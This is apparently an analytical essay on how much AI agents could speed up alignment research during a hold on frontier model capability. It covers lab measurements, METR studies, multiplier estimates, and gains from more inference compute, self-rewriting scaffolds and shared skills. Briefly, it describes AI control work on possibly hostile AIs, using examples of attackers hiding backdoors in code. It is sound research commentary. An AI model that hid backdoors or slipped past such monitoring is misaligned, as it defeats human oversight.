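OpenAI measured success by having an AI classifier read records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had completed it. The September study left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably removed many of the open-ended tasks that matter most in alignment research. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

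The November study used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

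Researchers decide what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. With those success rates, moving from one-tenth monitoring and nine-tenths serving code to an even split would raise the share of tasks completed from 30 to 52 percent, even if the agents had not improved. Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks in the same time band.

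METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble alignment research more than monitoring a training run does.

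In interviews, OpenAI's own researchers made similar complaints about the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop." They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the coding agent Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

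Under Amdahl's law, if the 26 percent of work that Claude led took no time and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speedup would require Claude to also help with the tasks that people lead, which it certainly does to some extent.

### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview. The median answer was about four times as much, gentic.news reports. In self-reports that METR collected, the figure was about two times. Respondents in both groups may be sincerely mistaken, and both METR and Anthropic warn against taking the numbers literally.

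Anthropic's own assessment was lower than its staff's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Both assessments could be right if much of the extra output doesn't lead to research results.

METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own past research showing that such answers are poorly calibrated. Timing people with and without AI would be better evidence, but this is becoming harder. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time from start to finish on one task no longer measures how much work it took.

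### Comparing agents with people at the same cost

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. It is the budget, including chips for experiments, at which an agent makes as much progress on a problem as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people below that budget and less above it.

METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors estimated that a further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave agents the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let them try to beat it. After runs costing more than $10,000, the agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. By the contributors' estimate, $3,000 of human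 work would produce an improvement of about 1.2 percent.

METR calls these runs preliminary, and its setup was inefficient. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But cheaper runs would not have raised the agents' best results much, because the agents' progress had flattened out. The agents worked alone, and people and agents working together might have done better than either would alone.

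Running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples it can reach, then makes no more progress however long it tries. A second agent with the same reach has no apples left to pick, though people can still reach the higher ones.

This account is discouraging for a capability hold. Adding copies would exhaust the easy gains on a problem sooner, but reaching the harder ones would take a better model or a scaffold that extended what the old one could do. The limit applies to each problem separately, so a million copies could still do a lot if alignment research contains many problems with easy gains left.

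### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on research progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, which covers clearly defined tasks, the rate was 1.9 times the historical one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

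METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. This is consistent with splitting a twofold acceleration into factors that multiply, with about 1.7 (2^0.8) from AI and about 1.15 (2^0.2) from other causes.

Many people in the field had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz explains that the estimate depends on internal models because the public ones alone could show a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

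The investigation was not a controlled experiment, and the factor of 1.9 depends on the spacing of scores on an index, and that spacing has no firm basis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Still, this is the only measure here that is meant to capture what the extra activity produced.

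This measure doesn't directly apply to a hold on frontier capability, because it tracks how fast a company produces more capable models, which a hold would stop. Nobody has a comparable index for alignment. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, so it may not extend to research that depends on judgment.

OpenAI estimates that the number of workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It attributes this to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of its July security incident. Any recent increase in its alignment results could therefore come from more people working on alignment as well as from agents.

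### Better models or wider use

Nearly all these figures rose while the companies were also replacing their models. If model capability were held fixed, the figures could keep rising through wider use, better tools and more chips, but no longer through better models.

Use depends on more than the model. Median use grew 56-fold in OpenAI's research department, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. If all four had access to much the same models, the differences must come from the work they do and how quickly they changed their habits. But better models may have started the growth in every department. Willison suspects that a steep rise in researchers' use from late July began when OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, wider use was partly an effect of the better model, and it makes little sense to subtract the effect of one from the effect of the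 other.

There is stronger evidence that better models improve judgment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher had at difficult points in real projects. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In METR's speedrun trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that survived retesting, however much they spent. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did find some, although only about 70 percent of the best models' changes were good enough to keep.

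In Jaffe and Sherburn's trial, a new scaffold made an unchanged model perhaps 1.4 times as efficient, far less than the gain from successive models. Some Anthropic staff expect more from scaffolds. Four of 18 surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

The causes of the change in OpenAI's success rates cannot be separated using the published data, because the models, the scaffolds and the choice of tasks all changed between March and October. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose by 23 points, and the part of that rise that did not need a better model could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of it.

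A company could separate the effects of tools, compute and model capability by saving a set of real research tasks and running its March model on them twice, once with the tools it had in March and once with those from October. Giving both runs the same token budget would isolate the effect of the tools, and a third run with a larger budget would show what more compute adds. The October model could then attempt the same tasks with the October tools. Its improvement over the March model with the same tools would show what the company would have given up by holding model capability at the March level.

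## Estimates of the total research multiplier

Published estimates of how much AI labor could speed up research range from about 2 times to 50 times, partly because they measure different things. They differ in whether they count labor or progress, and in whether they concern today's models or AIs as good as the best human researchers. Several also let the models improve along the way, which a hold on frontier capability would forbid.

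### Coding labor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AIs will reach a series of milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also match the top human researcher in research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI 2040: Plan A* holds frontier capability at this last level.

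In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimates coding uplift, the factor by which AI increases coding labor at a leading company. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2 today and 20 when Automated Coder arrives; the full model's estimate for that milestone is 32. His estimate for today is based partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt, who thinks AI increases total R&D labor by a factor of 1.7.

These figures count labor, mostly coding labor. The AI Futures Model uses a duplication exponent of about 0.5, so 20 times the coding labor makes coding about 4.5 times as fast. If coding took up half of all research time, research as a whole would be only 1.6 times as fast. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guesses that they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall R&D to go twice as fast, because progress also depends on compute.

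Kokotajlo expects the part of the uplift above 1 to double every five months, which would raise the total uplift from 2x to 20x in about 21 months. Much of that rise would come from better models and would not happen if frontier capability were held fixed from today.

The AI Futures Project's older *Takeoff Forecast* defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI that lets a company use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Multiplying the two factors of 30 gives 900, but that number comes from the definition and isn't a forecast of how much AIs of a given capability would contribute.

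### Greenblatt's count of top researchers

Greenblatt gave a more complete conversion from copies to researchers in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He considered the moment when AIs can do all of an AI company's research and even its best scientists add little. He called his inputs rough guesses:

| Step | AI workers |
|---|---|
| Human-equivalent workers on the chips he expected around 2029 or 2030 | 100 million |
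| Allowing ten times the inference compute per worker | 10 million |
| Allowing ten times more to match the very best researchers | 1 million |
| Running fewer copies, each 50 times as fast as a person | 20,000 |

The estimated 50-fold speedup comes from four advantages. The AIs write about 5 times as fast as people work, and running day and night gives another factor of 3. Handing easier subtasks to faster, weaker models doubles the speed, and so does better coordination. Multiplying these factors gives 60, rounded down to 50.

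Greenblatt compares this workforce with the 2,000 to 5,000 researchers he expected OpenAI to have, whom he counts as equivalent to 200 to 400 top researchers. The AIs would therefore supply 2,500 to 5,000 times as much labor. Using his preferred settings, which include penalties for duplicated work and scarce experiment compute, he estimates that algorithmic progress would be about 50 times as fast. He distrusts such a long extrapolation and lowers his median to about 20, or perhaps a bit less. He also considers a multiplier of 2 or 3 plausible if experiment compute is a severe bottleneck. AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed gave a similar range, from 2 to 20 times with abundant AI labor, and stressed how unsure they were.

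Greenblatt's figure describes the pace of research at the start of full automation, before the AIs have built better successors. That makes it more useful for a hold than most of the others, especially since he would like companies to pause at about that level of capability. But it concerns AI research in general, where researchers can use benchmarks to tell whether an idea worked. It also doesn't cover a hold before full automation, when people would still have to do part of the research.

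### Estimates in which the models improve

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion keeps compute constant but includes a feedback loop that a hold on capability is supposed to prevent. AI labor in the model grows in proportion to the level of software, a term that covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolds. Better software gives the company more AI labor, which then improves the software further.

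METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also has capability rising throughout. It treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, so it can't show what happens when AI copies are good at one and poor at the other.

*How to pace the US frontier* models something closer to a real policy. The AI Futures Project assumes that its proposed minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research take effect when Automated Coder arrives, leaving 5 percent for capabilities research. It also assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities research would. Capability still rises in these projections, but more slowly. The projections don't estimate how much alignment research the 25 percent would produce.

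For its work on Plan A, the group changed its takeoff model so that software improvements take effect only after a company uses them to train a new AI model. This slows the predicted takeoff somewhat. During a hold that forbids such training, the improvements would accumulate unused.

### Alignment compared with capabilities research

Most of these estimates concern AI research in general, but alignment may speed up by a different factor. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* asks which fields AI will speed up tenfold first. The author scored five safety fields and five capabilities fields from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI should speed up the field more easily. The scores combine the author's own judgments with ratings from three AI models. Safety fields averaged 5.21 and capabilities fields 6.45.

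The gap comes mostly from feedback. The safety fields average 3.4 on how clearly researchers can tell success from failure, compared with 7.5 for the capabilities fields. The safety fields score higher on freedom from compute limits, at 8.1 compared with 4.5. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities got the highest overall score among the safety fields (5.93) and alignment theory the lowest (4.04).

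These scores can't be converted into speedups, and they don't cover how well the work divides among copies or where people slow it down. But they suggest that extra copies working on alignment would run short of experiment compute less often than copies working on capabilities, and would more often produce work that nobody can judge.

One commenter expects alignment to fare better than the scores imply. Once AIs can do most week-long tasks, finding out whether a change made them more capable may take weeks, because the test tasks have to be long. But many safety researchers would still learn a lot from tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter says this delay wouldn't apply to research on efficiency, where capability stays the same, or on pretraining, where perplexity is already a good quick measure.

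| Estimate | AI capability assumed | What it counts | Result | Is capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, coding uplift | Automated Coder | Coding labor | 20 to 32 times | At one level, but better models are needed to reach it |
| METR, Anthropic note | Current models or slightly better | R&D progress | 2 times, when researchers are 3.5 times as productive | No |
| Greenblatt, 80,000 Hours | Full automation of AI research | Algorithmic progress | 50 times, lowered to about 20 | Yes, since it describes the starting pace |
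| Forethought, software explosion | Full automation and beyond | Software progress | Changes as software improves | No |
| METR, simpler model | Rising to 99 percent automation | Date of automation | About 2032 | No |
| AI Futures Project, pacing | Automated Coder and beyond | Capability over time | Slower growth | No |
| *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* | Rising | Which fields speed up tenfold first | Mostly capabilities | No |
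| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | Top human experts | Alignment progress | Over a decade of human work in a few years | Yes |

Kokotajlo's is the only estimate here for alignment research at a fixed level of capability, and he didn't calculate it.

### The running example

In the running example, AIs add 173,000 workdays of labor a day to the work of 1,000 human alignment researchers, so total labor grows 174-fold. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, the work that AI can do goes about 13 times as fast.

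If 10 percent of the work stays at the human pace, because it needs human judgment or has to wait for something, research that used to take 100 days now takes about 17 days, 10 for that part and about 7 for the rest. Progress is therefore about 6 times as fast, although labor is 174 times as large.

This table varies the duplication exponent, the tokens per workday and the share of work that stays at the human pace. Each result is a progress multiplier:

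| Exponent | Tokens per workday | 1 percent at human pace | 10 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 billion | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 100 million | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 10 million | 17 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 billion | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 million | 12 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 million | 30 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 billion | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
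| 0.7 | 100 million | 27 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 10 million | 65 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The share at the human pace affects the result most. Starting from 5.9, changing that share alone moves the result between 1.9 and 12. A hundredfold change in tokens per workday moves it only between 3.2 and 8.2, and changing the exponent moves it between 4.7 and 8.0. The share also determines how much the other two matter. At 30 percent, every result lies between 1.9 and 3.3, so a developer gains little from more chips or better coordination. At 1 percent, the results range from 3.1 to 65.

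Nobody has measured this share for alignment research. For capabilities research, the estimated 1.7-fold speedup from AI at Anthropic implies an upper limit of 1/1.7, or about 59 percent, which assumes that the work AI speeds up already takes no time. The true share is probably lower, since AI still takes time to do its part and companies don't yet run copies on the scale of the example. The share could be higher for alignment than for capabilities, because more of the work depends on judgment.

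Greenblatt's figures provide a rough check on the multiplier of 6. He gets 20 times the progress with 2,500 to 5,000 times the labor, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.35 to 0.38. With an exponent in that range, 174 times the labor gives a multiplier of 6 or 7. The close match is partly luck, since Greenblatt assumes full automation, with no work left at human pace, and his losses come from duplicated work and scarce compute.

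Two changes to the example lower the result. First, if each AI workday needs 48 minutes of human review, 1,000 reviewers can check 10,000 AI workdays each day. Usable labor is then only ten times the human labor, and progress is 2.6 times as fast instead of 5.9.

The calculation also assumes that the whole team does the human-paced work and the remaining work at separate times. If instead 100 of the 1,000 researchers had been doing the work that only people can do while the other 900 did the rest, the AIs would take over the rest and free the 900 to join the 100. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times as many people would do that work 3.2 times as fast, so the whole project could speed up by at most a factor of 3.2. A shortage of experiment compute would lower all these figures further.

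### Whether quantity can replace quality

The example so far counts an AI workday as equal to a human one. If the average AI workday were worth only a tenth as much, the multiplier would fall from 5.9 to 3.2, just as it would with ten times the token use. Something like this may already be happening with code. As one possible explanation for Anthropic's huge code output, METR suggests that much of the new code is work nobody would have bothered to do before AI, and is perhaps 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.

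Matching an excellent researcher takes far more copies. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a top researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a median one, because the top researcher learns more from each experiment. In their model, taste multiplies the value of all experiments and is not subject to a duplication penalty. A company would need 16 times as many median researchers to get the same fourfold gain from extra labor if the exponent on labor is 0.5, or 32 times as many if it is 0.4. If experiment compute is the bottleneck, even an unlimited number might not be enough.

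A hold also rules out one way to improve research taste. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, points out that automated research could speed up because each AI gets smarter over time, as well as because there are more of them. He also mentions that AIs presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and a hold wouldn't remove that advantage.

Mediocre work is also more useful in some fields than in others. In the comments on the forum post, Ben West argues that a pile of mediocre ideas about pretraining is probably not much use. But researchers in AI control, who try to get safe work out of possibly hostile AIs, can use thousands of examples of an attacker hiding a back door in code, even if each would fool only an amateur. The post's author agreed, and expects evaluations of dangerous capabilities to benefit from quantity too.

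The post's ratings give some support to the view that most alignment work is ordinary engineering. The post scores fields out of 10 on how much they rely on routine work rather than new insight. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 7.6, AI control 6.1 and alignment theory 1.5. If safety mostly requires better tests, monitors and training data, many competent copies could do most of the work. If it requires a new theory of how minds acquire goals, those copies might spend the entire period of fixed capability on the easy parts.

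In the running example, more chips can make up for work that is less valuable on average, but not for work that the copies can't do, which adds to the share done at the human pace. If that share rises from 10 to 30 percent, the multiplier drops to 2.8, and unlimited labor could raise it only to 3.3.

A developer can sometimes improve the quality of AI work by using more inference compute per worker, as Greenblatt assumes when he uses ten times as much to match the best researchers. If this let the copies take over enough of the difficult work to cut the human-paced share from 30 to 10 percent, the multiplier in the example would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, even with a tenth of the AI workdays. This slight gain depends on longer thinking producing better judgment.

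The AI Futures Project relies more on time. One of Plan A's authors concedes, in a comment on the plan, that AIs may not become philosophically competent by default and that making them so may be very difficult. The author mainly replies that Plan A would give many people access to AIs of roughly human level for years.

### Years of progress per year of hold

A progress multiplier of 6 means that each year of a hold yields as much research as the original 1,000 researchers would have done in six years. With an exponent of 0.5 and 100 million tokens per workday, holds of different lengths would yield these years of human research:

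| Length of hold | 50 percent at human pace | 30 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (within Plan C's range) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 years (within Plan B's range) | 3.7 | 5.7 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 19 | 28 | 59 | 118 |

The ten-year figures are the least reliable. Copies may use up the problems that suit them in the first few years, and a larger share of the remaining work would then need people. But the number of copies would also grow. Kokotajlo expects the AI population to double once or twice a year during Plan A's pause. Three years of annual doubling would raise the multiplier in the example from 5.9 to 8.1 if 10 percent of the work stays at the human pace, but only from 2.8 to 3.1 if 30 percent does.

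His hope that a billion fast AIs could do in about three years what would take people more than a decade therefore depends mainly on how much of alignment research has to go at the human pace. If that share is more than about 30 percent, no number of AIs would be enough. AIs at the level of top experts might get it well below that, though people would still have to wait for some experiments and check some results.

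Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that three months is far too little time, even with expert-level AIs. In the running example, three months would yield about a year and a half of human research. He expects that developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Extra copies would do little to shorten a training run.

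If the United States alone held capability fixed, it could probably do so for about a year, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need roughly that long to catch up. The group's minimum share of compute for safety research starts at 5 percent and later rises to 25 percent. On chips equal to OpenAI's in 2025, those shares would supply 22,000 and 109,000 AI workdays a day. If all of that compute ran copies for 1,000 researchers, and 10 percent of the work stayed at the human pace, a year might yield about 3.5 years of progress at the 5 percent share and 5.4 years at the 25 percent share.

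Starting the hold with more capable models could matter more than this fivefold increase in compute. If better models cut the human-paced share of research from 30 to 10 percent, a six-month hold with them would yield slightly more research than a year-long hold with the weaker models.

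## How a system grows more capable while its model stays the same

In the running example, a copy works as well on the last day of the hold as on the first. Real copies would probably get better even if nobody changed the model's weights, because developers would give them more time to think, better scaffolds and a growing stock of notes. A rule that covers only the weights would allow these gains in capability.

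### Non-model gains

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains. The group, mostly from Google DeepMind, defines them as capability improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training, and sorts them by source. They give the definition in words, but it is easier to use in symbols:

non-model gain = P(M, c′, S′, A′) − P(M, c, S, A)

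P is the system's performance on a set of tasks, and M is the model. Primes mark new values. Increasing the inference compute per task, c, gives an inference gain. Improving the scaffold, S, gives a systems gain. Adding restricted resources, A, such as classified data, gives an asset gain.

An inference gain always leaves the model's weights unchanged, but systems gains and asset gains may change them. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, and fine-tuning changes the weights. An asset such as a classified document doesn't change the weights if the model reads it while working, but does if a developer trains the model on it. The largest asset gain they cite came from a specialized data set, which was worth as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, and it probably involved training.

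Their evidence for inference gains includes a Qwen model with only four billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new method to apply extra computing to each problem. For systems gains, they cite Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. These cases show that extra computing and tools can matter a lot, but don't measure how much one model improves, and the group asks for better measurements.

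An older proposal offers a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson and colleagues, defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as:

CEG = C′ / C

An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of the improved model and C′ is the training compute that a model of the same family would need to perform equally well without the improvement. If a scaffold lets a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations match one trained with 10^26, the scaffold's gain is 5. The same scaffold might let a model trained at a cap of 10^26 operations perform like one trained with five times as much compute. Researchers can often find only a lower bound on the gain, by showing that a small model with the improvement beats a larger one without it. The measure depends on the model family, and it has become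 less useful as training compute has become a worse guide to capability.

### More computing per task

Longer reasoning is the clearest example of an inference gain. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights solved 37.8 percent of 60 competition mathematics problems when allowed 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 46.5 percent with 4,000, and 53.8 percent with 8,000. Each doubling added a similar number of points, so steady gains required exponentially more tokens.

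The UK's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
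| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks may be small because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores did plateau, hardly improving with 600 times as many tokens. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens.

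These scores are generous, because a model could submit many answers and get credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. Copies working on alignment would often lack this feedback.

Voting needs no feedback, since a program asks the model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 attempts would be right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 attempts 98 percent. If the model picks the right answer only 40 percent of the time, those figures would fall to 25 and 2 percent. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would leave the overall score at 50 percent.

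In search, a program has the model propose several next steps for a partial solution, scores them, and continues from the most promising. The program can abandon bad paths early only if it can score unfinished work reliably. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that tree search is sometimes much slower than simpler methods and only slightly better. The gains from extra computing usually disappear when the task ends, unless the scaffold saves what the model found.

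*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the returns vary so much because extra computing helps most when a model is competent at a task but unreliable. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1 to 1 percent on a nearly impossible task, from 10 to 65 percent on a hard one, and from 95 to almost 100 percent on an easy one. If model capability were held fixed at a higher level, more tasks would fall in the range where extra attempts help. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently.

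### Scaffolds that agents rewrite

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves its own scaffold by trial and error. They started with one simple coding agent, which ran a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
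2. The agent read the logs of its own test runs and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. It wrote the feature into a copy of its own code, creating a new agent.
4. The new agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one, so some of the 30-point gain probably came from extra inference compute. Some of the best agents descended from agents that had scored worse than their parents, so it was important to keep old agents in the archive.

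The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues consider the system inherently limited by the model it uses. But the new scaffold also helped a different model, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 19 percent with the original scaffold to 59.5 percent. Scaffolds that developers improve during a hold could therefore add to the jump in capability when they release the next model.

Newer models have less to gain from this. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) began with a 49-line scaffold and had each model rewrite it five times, using records from five benchmarks. On tasks held back for testing, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by about 5 points, which put it level with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI's engineers built. Nearly all of that gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, and the share of wrong answers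 didn't fall.

Xu also tried Sol's new scaffold on five benchmarks that weren't used in the rewriting. The average score rose by 12.5 points, mostly because of one benchmark where long search results had crashed the original scaffold. Cutting those results short raised the score from 34 to 90. The other four scores rose by 1.6 points on average, which could be chance. On one of those four, a version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues had also used, Sol scored 78 percent with both the 49-line scaffold and the new one. The 2025 scaffold had mostly made up for weaknesses that the newer model no longer had.

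Scaffolds can fix wrong answers as well as prevent crashes. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 also gained about 5 points, more than half of them from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

Self-rewriting can also make a system worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, wrote a scaffold that deleted too much of the conversation to save space. Its runs became longer because it had lost information it needed. Luna treated the extra length as pointless repetition and deleted still more, and its average score fell 9 points overall. Xu's system accepted any new version that ran. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model also proposed changes to its own scaffold, but the system tested each one before accepting it. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

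### Notes, skills and shared findings

After five rounds, Sol's scaffold was only 430 lines long. The notes and procedures that copies of the model write for one another have no similar natural limit and could keep growing for as long as frontier model capability is held fixed.

An agent can learn a lot from its own work within a single task. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), five fixed models worked for 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks and got feedback on what they submitted. Their average scores closely followed this curve:

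S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half of S_max, and β controls how steeply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4, 49.8 after 8 and 51.3 after 12. Those scores fit a ceiling of about 55, so another 12 hours would add less than 2 points. The ceiling applies only to the tested conditions, and new tools or information could raise it.

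The agent benefited from its accumulated experience as well as from the extra time. On 17 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. When it spent the same total time on six separate attempts, with no memory carried between them, its best result averaged 36.1.

Notes can also carry experience from one session to the next. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had frozen models handle 97 simulated bank customer requests four times each. After a failure, the model saw the correct actions and wrote a rule for next time. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Mistral Large did 22 points better when it could read Sonnet 5's notes. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and part of the gain came from remembering answers, since the models saw the same requests again. Mistral Large reached 2.6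 times its normal success rate when it was shown the correct actions, but 1.6 times when it was told only whether it had succeeded. Open-ended alignment research would often provide neither kind of feedback.

Developers also give agents skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a type of task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. They helped most in natural science (29 points) and much less in software engineering (12 points), where models already know the usual procedures. But three of the systems did 8 to 12 points worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Some of these self-written skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and others went unused.

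Testing makes self-written skills much more useful. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method that repeatedly revises skills. The revised skills raised an agent's success on the same benchmark from 45.5 to 60.7 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for skills that people had selected. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes another system whose success rate fell from 71.1 to 41.1 percent when its developers removed the program that checked new skills.

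Very large skill collections can also be hard to search. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had to find useful skills among 34,000. They often chose badly, and when the collection lacked the skills people had selected for the tasks, the agents did little better than with no skills. Millions of copies could write far more notes than any one copy could search well.

The most important case for a hold on model capability is agents sharing research notes over months, and it is largely untested. In the agent teams that Zhou and colleagues studied, a leader agent reviews each finished project and updates a library of research advice, findings and procedures for later teams. The study did not measure whether the library helped those teams. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scaling law relating performance to experience, storage, and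 the computing spent on reading and writing notes. The law is still a hypothesis, and the exponents that would show how fast performance rises have not been measured.

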